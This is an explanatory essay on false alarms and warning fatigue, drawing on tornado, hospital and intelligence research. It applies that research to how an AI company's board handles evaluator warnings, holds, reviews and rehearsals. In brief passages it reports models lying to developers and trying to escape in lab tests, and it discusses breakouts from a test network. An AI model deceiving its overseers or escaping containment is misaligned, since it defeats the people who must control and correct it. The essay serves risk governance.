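A compliance score of 1 means the advice did not change what students did. Students generally did worst with the aid that raised the most false alarms. But they also stopped following the aid that raised the fewest, perhaps because it missed most of the freezing nights. LeClerc and Joslyn considered the cry-wolf effect significant but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

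Some students also saw the probability of freezing, and this helped more than reducing false alarms. When the aid's threshold was 20%, seeing the probability cut the average expected cost of a decision from about $1,050 to $991, compared with a best possible figure of $920. These students also followed the advice more often and trusted it more, though the difference in trust could have been chance. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without showing probabilities made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance.

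Hospitals have a more extreme problem, known as alarm fatigue. In 2014, Drew and colleagues reported that bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco sounded 187 alarms per bed per day. Of the more than 12,000 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. In 2015, Bonafide and colleagues reported that nurses filmed at a children's hospital responded more slowly when more alarms that needed no action had sounded in the previous two hours. Nurses with more alarms may also have been busier, so fatigue may not explain all of the delay.

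### Why the results differ

People in the two tornado surveys did not know how often their local warnings were false. In Lim's surveys, they estimated 39% on average, but the actual share was 87% or 88%. In Trainor's, nearly two-thirds rated false alarms as very rare, although most of their counties had a rate above 50%. Oddly, the actual rate still predicted behaviour in Trainor's survey, while the perceived rate did not. People may react to particular nights they remember without being able to estimate a rate. Alternatively, counties with many false alarms may differ in another way, such as having storms that are harder to see. If so, reducing false alarms would not make people more likely to shelter.

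Lim's surveys were also less able to detect an effect because actual false-alarm rates varied so little. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false.

In the laboratory, people see the result of each decision at once and can learn how reliable an alarm is. A household may get a few tornado warnings a year and never find out whether a tornado touched down ten miles away. Nurses are more like the laboratory participants, because they hear alarms constantly and can check the patient. They are also trained to respond, but false alarms evidently still make them less responsive.

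### How much of this applies to a board

The hypothetical committee would decide five or six cases a year, far too few to cause alarm fatigue. The hospital evidence is more relevant to the staff who watch automatic monitors of a model's behaviour, because they might see hundreds of flags a day.

Directors are more likely to lose faith in a particular person or team. A single false alarm in May 1973 was enough to weaken the Israeli chief of staff's position that October. In 2008 Western governments hesitated to accept Georgia's account of Russian intentions because Georgia had a reputation for raising false alarms (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020, *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*). Those governments had professional analysts and received few such warnings, so they resemble a board more than a household in Alabama does.

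Nobody has measured the cry-wolf effect in boardrooms, and the percentages from tornado studies would mean little there. The finding about probabilities is the most likely to carry over, because the students faced the same kind of choice as the board, between a small certain loss and a larger possible one. But they were playing for a few dollars, and none of them saw alarms that were wrong as often as the company's. Another advantage of stating a probability is that the later tests don't contradict an estimate of 7.5%, whereas they would have proved the report wrong if the evaluator had written "this model is dangerous".

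### GPT-2: false alarm or reasonable precaution?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. The company published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It called this decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right and promised to discuss it again in six months. Journalists simplified this in headlines that called the model "too dangerous to release", and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

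OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Companies later sold far more capable models to the public, and GPT-2 became a standard example of AI developers exaggerating a danger.

If the warning was that GPT-2 would do serious harm, it was a false alarm as far as anyone can tell. The delay may have prevented some misuse, but two graduate students published their own version of the full model in August, with no obvious ill effects. Later models did make fake text and spam cheaper to produce, but they were much stronger and came years later, so they don't show that the warning about GPT-2 was right. If OpenAI meant only that it could not rule out serious misuse, the warning was accurate.

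OpenAI's decision to delay releasing the full version of GPT-2 was reasonable. Nobody had experience of how people would misuse such a model, and OpenAI could not have taken it back once it was public. The delay did the company little harm, since it was not selling GPT-2, although other researchers had to wait nine months to study the full version. The benefit was probably small too, because outsiders needed only six months to copy the model, but a precaution with such minor drawbacks is worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of preventing harm. OpenAI's main mistake was that it didn't publish how likely it thought harm was or what result would show its fears to be unfounded, which left the public to judge the decision by how things turned out.

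### Growing used to mild incidents

False alarms may make people stop believing in a danger, while many real but mild incidents may make them tolerate a danger they still believe in, as NASA did with its damaged seals.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online material, explains why they do not count on warnings to prevent this. Models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". There was always a reassuring detail, such as that the test was contrived or that the model misbehaved only occasionally. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that when a later model tries a little harder, people will treat it as old news. Developers also have reasons to play down each result,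 so experts may never agree on what any particular result means.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a disaster would help much either. It would probably involve a weaker system, and companies could respond that they need stronger models for defence. They point out that the COVID pandemic did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses, even though nobody could rule out a laboratory leak as its cause.

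Events in 2026 partly contradict this, since the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to pause training and Anthropic to search its logs. But both companies were reacting to a break-in at a real organisation. OpenAI had failed to act on milder signs before the break-in, which fits the book's account well.

The book argues that people will use warnings well only if they have prepared, because a shock tends to favour whoever already has a plan. For example, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an opportunity to do so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the most advanced AI development now, without waiting for a clearer sign. People who reject that conclusion can still accept the argument for preparing. A company that decides beforehand how it will respond to a breakout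 will find it harder to make excuses afterwards.

Counting mild incidents also helps. Suppose that one in every 100 breakouts from a test network does serious damage. A company that has had 20 breakouts ran an 18% risk of at least one serious case, even if all 20 turned out to be harmless. The board could decide in advance that three breakouts of the same kind within three months will trigger the same review as one that does damage.

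### Reviewing the decision

A review should begin with what people believed at the time and why. The committee can take this from the evaluator's form and its own dated records, which are more reliable than memory. Ikani and colleagues note that analysts may understate how surprised they were, because surprise suggests a professional failure, while decision-makers may exaggerate their surprise to excuse not having acted.

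The reviewers should then judge the decision separately from its outcome. Ikani and colleagues propose six criteria, three for the people who produce a warning and three for those who receive it. They drew on six cases and more than 170 interviews, and developed the criteria to judge whether governments should have been surprised by events such as the Arab uprisings. Reviewers can also apply the criteria to a false alarm.

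| Criterion | Possible finding in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The estimate of 7.5% followed from the evidence and the stated base rate. |
| Timeliness | The report arrived early enough to build stronger safeguards. |
| Convincingness | The form persuaded the committee but not the executive in charge. |
| Attention | The executive and the committee both met their deadlines. |
| Openness to unwelcome claims | The executive's refusal repeated the engineer's view and did not answer the evaluator's. |
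| Acceptance of the analysis | The committee accepted that the first successful repeat had raised the estimate from 7.5% to 39%, and ordered a hold. |

On these findings, the company made a sound decision that turned out to be unnecessary, and only the executive who was right has something to explain. The reviewers should also consider what can excuse a poor performance: how hard the case was to diagnose, what skills and tools people had, and what else needed their attention.

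If the company had missed a real danger, the reviewers would first ask how surprised people were. Ikani and colleagues measure this by how far the event contradicted earlier beliefs, how many aspects of it were unexpected and how many of the relevant people it surprised. A cyberattack that the evaluator had warned about but the engineer thought unlikely would be a partial surprise, while an attack of a kind that nobody at the company had considered would be a complete one. The reviewers could not tell from the degree of surprise alone who was at fault. Ikani and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who separates wrong conclusions reached by a sound process from errors that better collection or analysis of information would have avoided. The company should change its process only in response to the avoidable errors.

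The company should then tell everyone who received the warning how the case ended. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that openness can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the message and its source. The company should also say whether the warning was justified when the evaluator gave it. People draw this distinction. In Trainor's survey, 41% described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, while 35% described it as a warning without good cause. The company should send one consistent explanation, unlike the government's first statements about encryption in December 2026.

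### Protecting a warner who was wrong

Other employees will watch what happens to the evaluator. Banning dismissal is not enough if the evaluator's bonus shrinks or the next interesting project goes to someone else. The committee could check the evaluator's pay and duties a year later, and the chair could thank the evaluator publicly for the report. This protection should cover only honest mistakes, and not an evaluator who misled the board by hiding four failed runs, whether or not the model was dangerous.

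Counting the reports that follow a false alarm is a useful check on whether it has discouraged evaluators from reporting. The invented company expects about 11 reports a year, so it would go three months without one by chance only about 7% of the time. If that happens soon after a false alarm, the committee should ask the evaluators whether they are holding back.

### Keeping score

A company can find out whose estimates to trust by recording them and comparing them with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the danger was real and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. The table compares three people who each repeat a single estimate across 13 cases, in one of which the danger is real.

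| Forecaster | Score for each false alarm | Score for the real danger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, always 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.0755 |
| Evaluator, always 7.5% | 0.0056 | 0.856 | 0.0710 |
| Alarmist, always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The engineer scores better than the evaluator in 12 of the 13 cases but worse overall, so a board that compared them after each false alarm would learn to trust the wrong person. The gap between their overall scores is still small after 13 cases, so the record becomes useful only after dozens. The score also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so the board still needs its action thresholds.

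Someone has to decide how each case turned out. When the committee opens a case, it should name the test that will settle it and set a date. Some cases will stay open, as the Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent cases did. The company should record these as unresolved, because counting them as false alarms would make its evaluators look less accurate than they are.

### When to change the threshold

After several false alarms, executives will want to demand stronger evidence before the next hold. They will usually have too few cases to justify this. Even if each warning had exactly the estimated 7.5% chance of being true, ten in a row would all prove false 46% of the time. If the board suspected that the true figure was only 2%, the point at which a hold stops being worthwhile, it would need about 40 consecutive false alarms before that record was ten times as likely under 2% as under 7.5%. At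 11 reports a year, this would take nearly four years.

The company can learn faster by running its tests on models known to be harmless, or by pooling its record with other developers' through the government. If a review finds a specific fault, such as a machine that engineers keep misconfiguring, the company should fix it immediately, because a fix reduces false alarms without causing the additional misses that a higher threshold would.

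American tornado forecasters have faced this trade-off. After a survey found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, they paid more attention to reducing false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that between 2011 and 2015 the share of warnings that were false fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes detected fell from 75% to 58%. Some of the missed tornadoes were weak, so the loss may be smaller than it looks. But Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that forecasters could not save lives by accepting lower detection to reduce false alarms, or by accepting more false alarms to raise detection.

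### Rehearsals

A board that faces a serious warning only once every few years will be out of practice when one comes. The company could rehearse with the board twice a year, using an invented report with realistic logs and the same deadlines as a real case. No study has tested this schedule for an AI company.

Some rehearsals should end in a false alarm, so that directors practise lifting a hold and explaining why. Others should start with a mild incident that resembles several earlier ones, to test whether anyone notices the pattern. The organisers could make the committee's chair unavailable, or have a journalist call with incomplete information. A government official should take part at least once, so that the company can check whether anyone answers the emergency number at night.

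Everyone involved in a rehearsal should know that it is one. An unannounced rehearsal is itself a false alarm, and staff may wonder whether the next real report is another exercise. The organisers should keep the results out of the forecasting record but write down how long each step took. If the committee needs until the following Tuesday to decide, the company should fix the delay before a real release is three weeks away.
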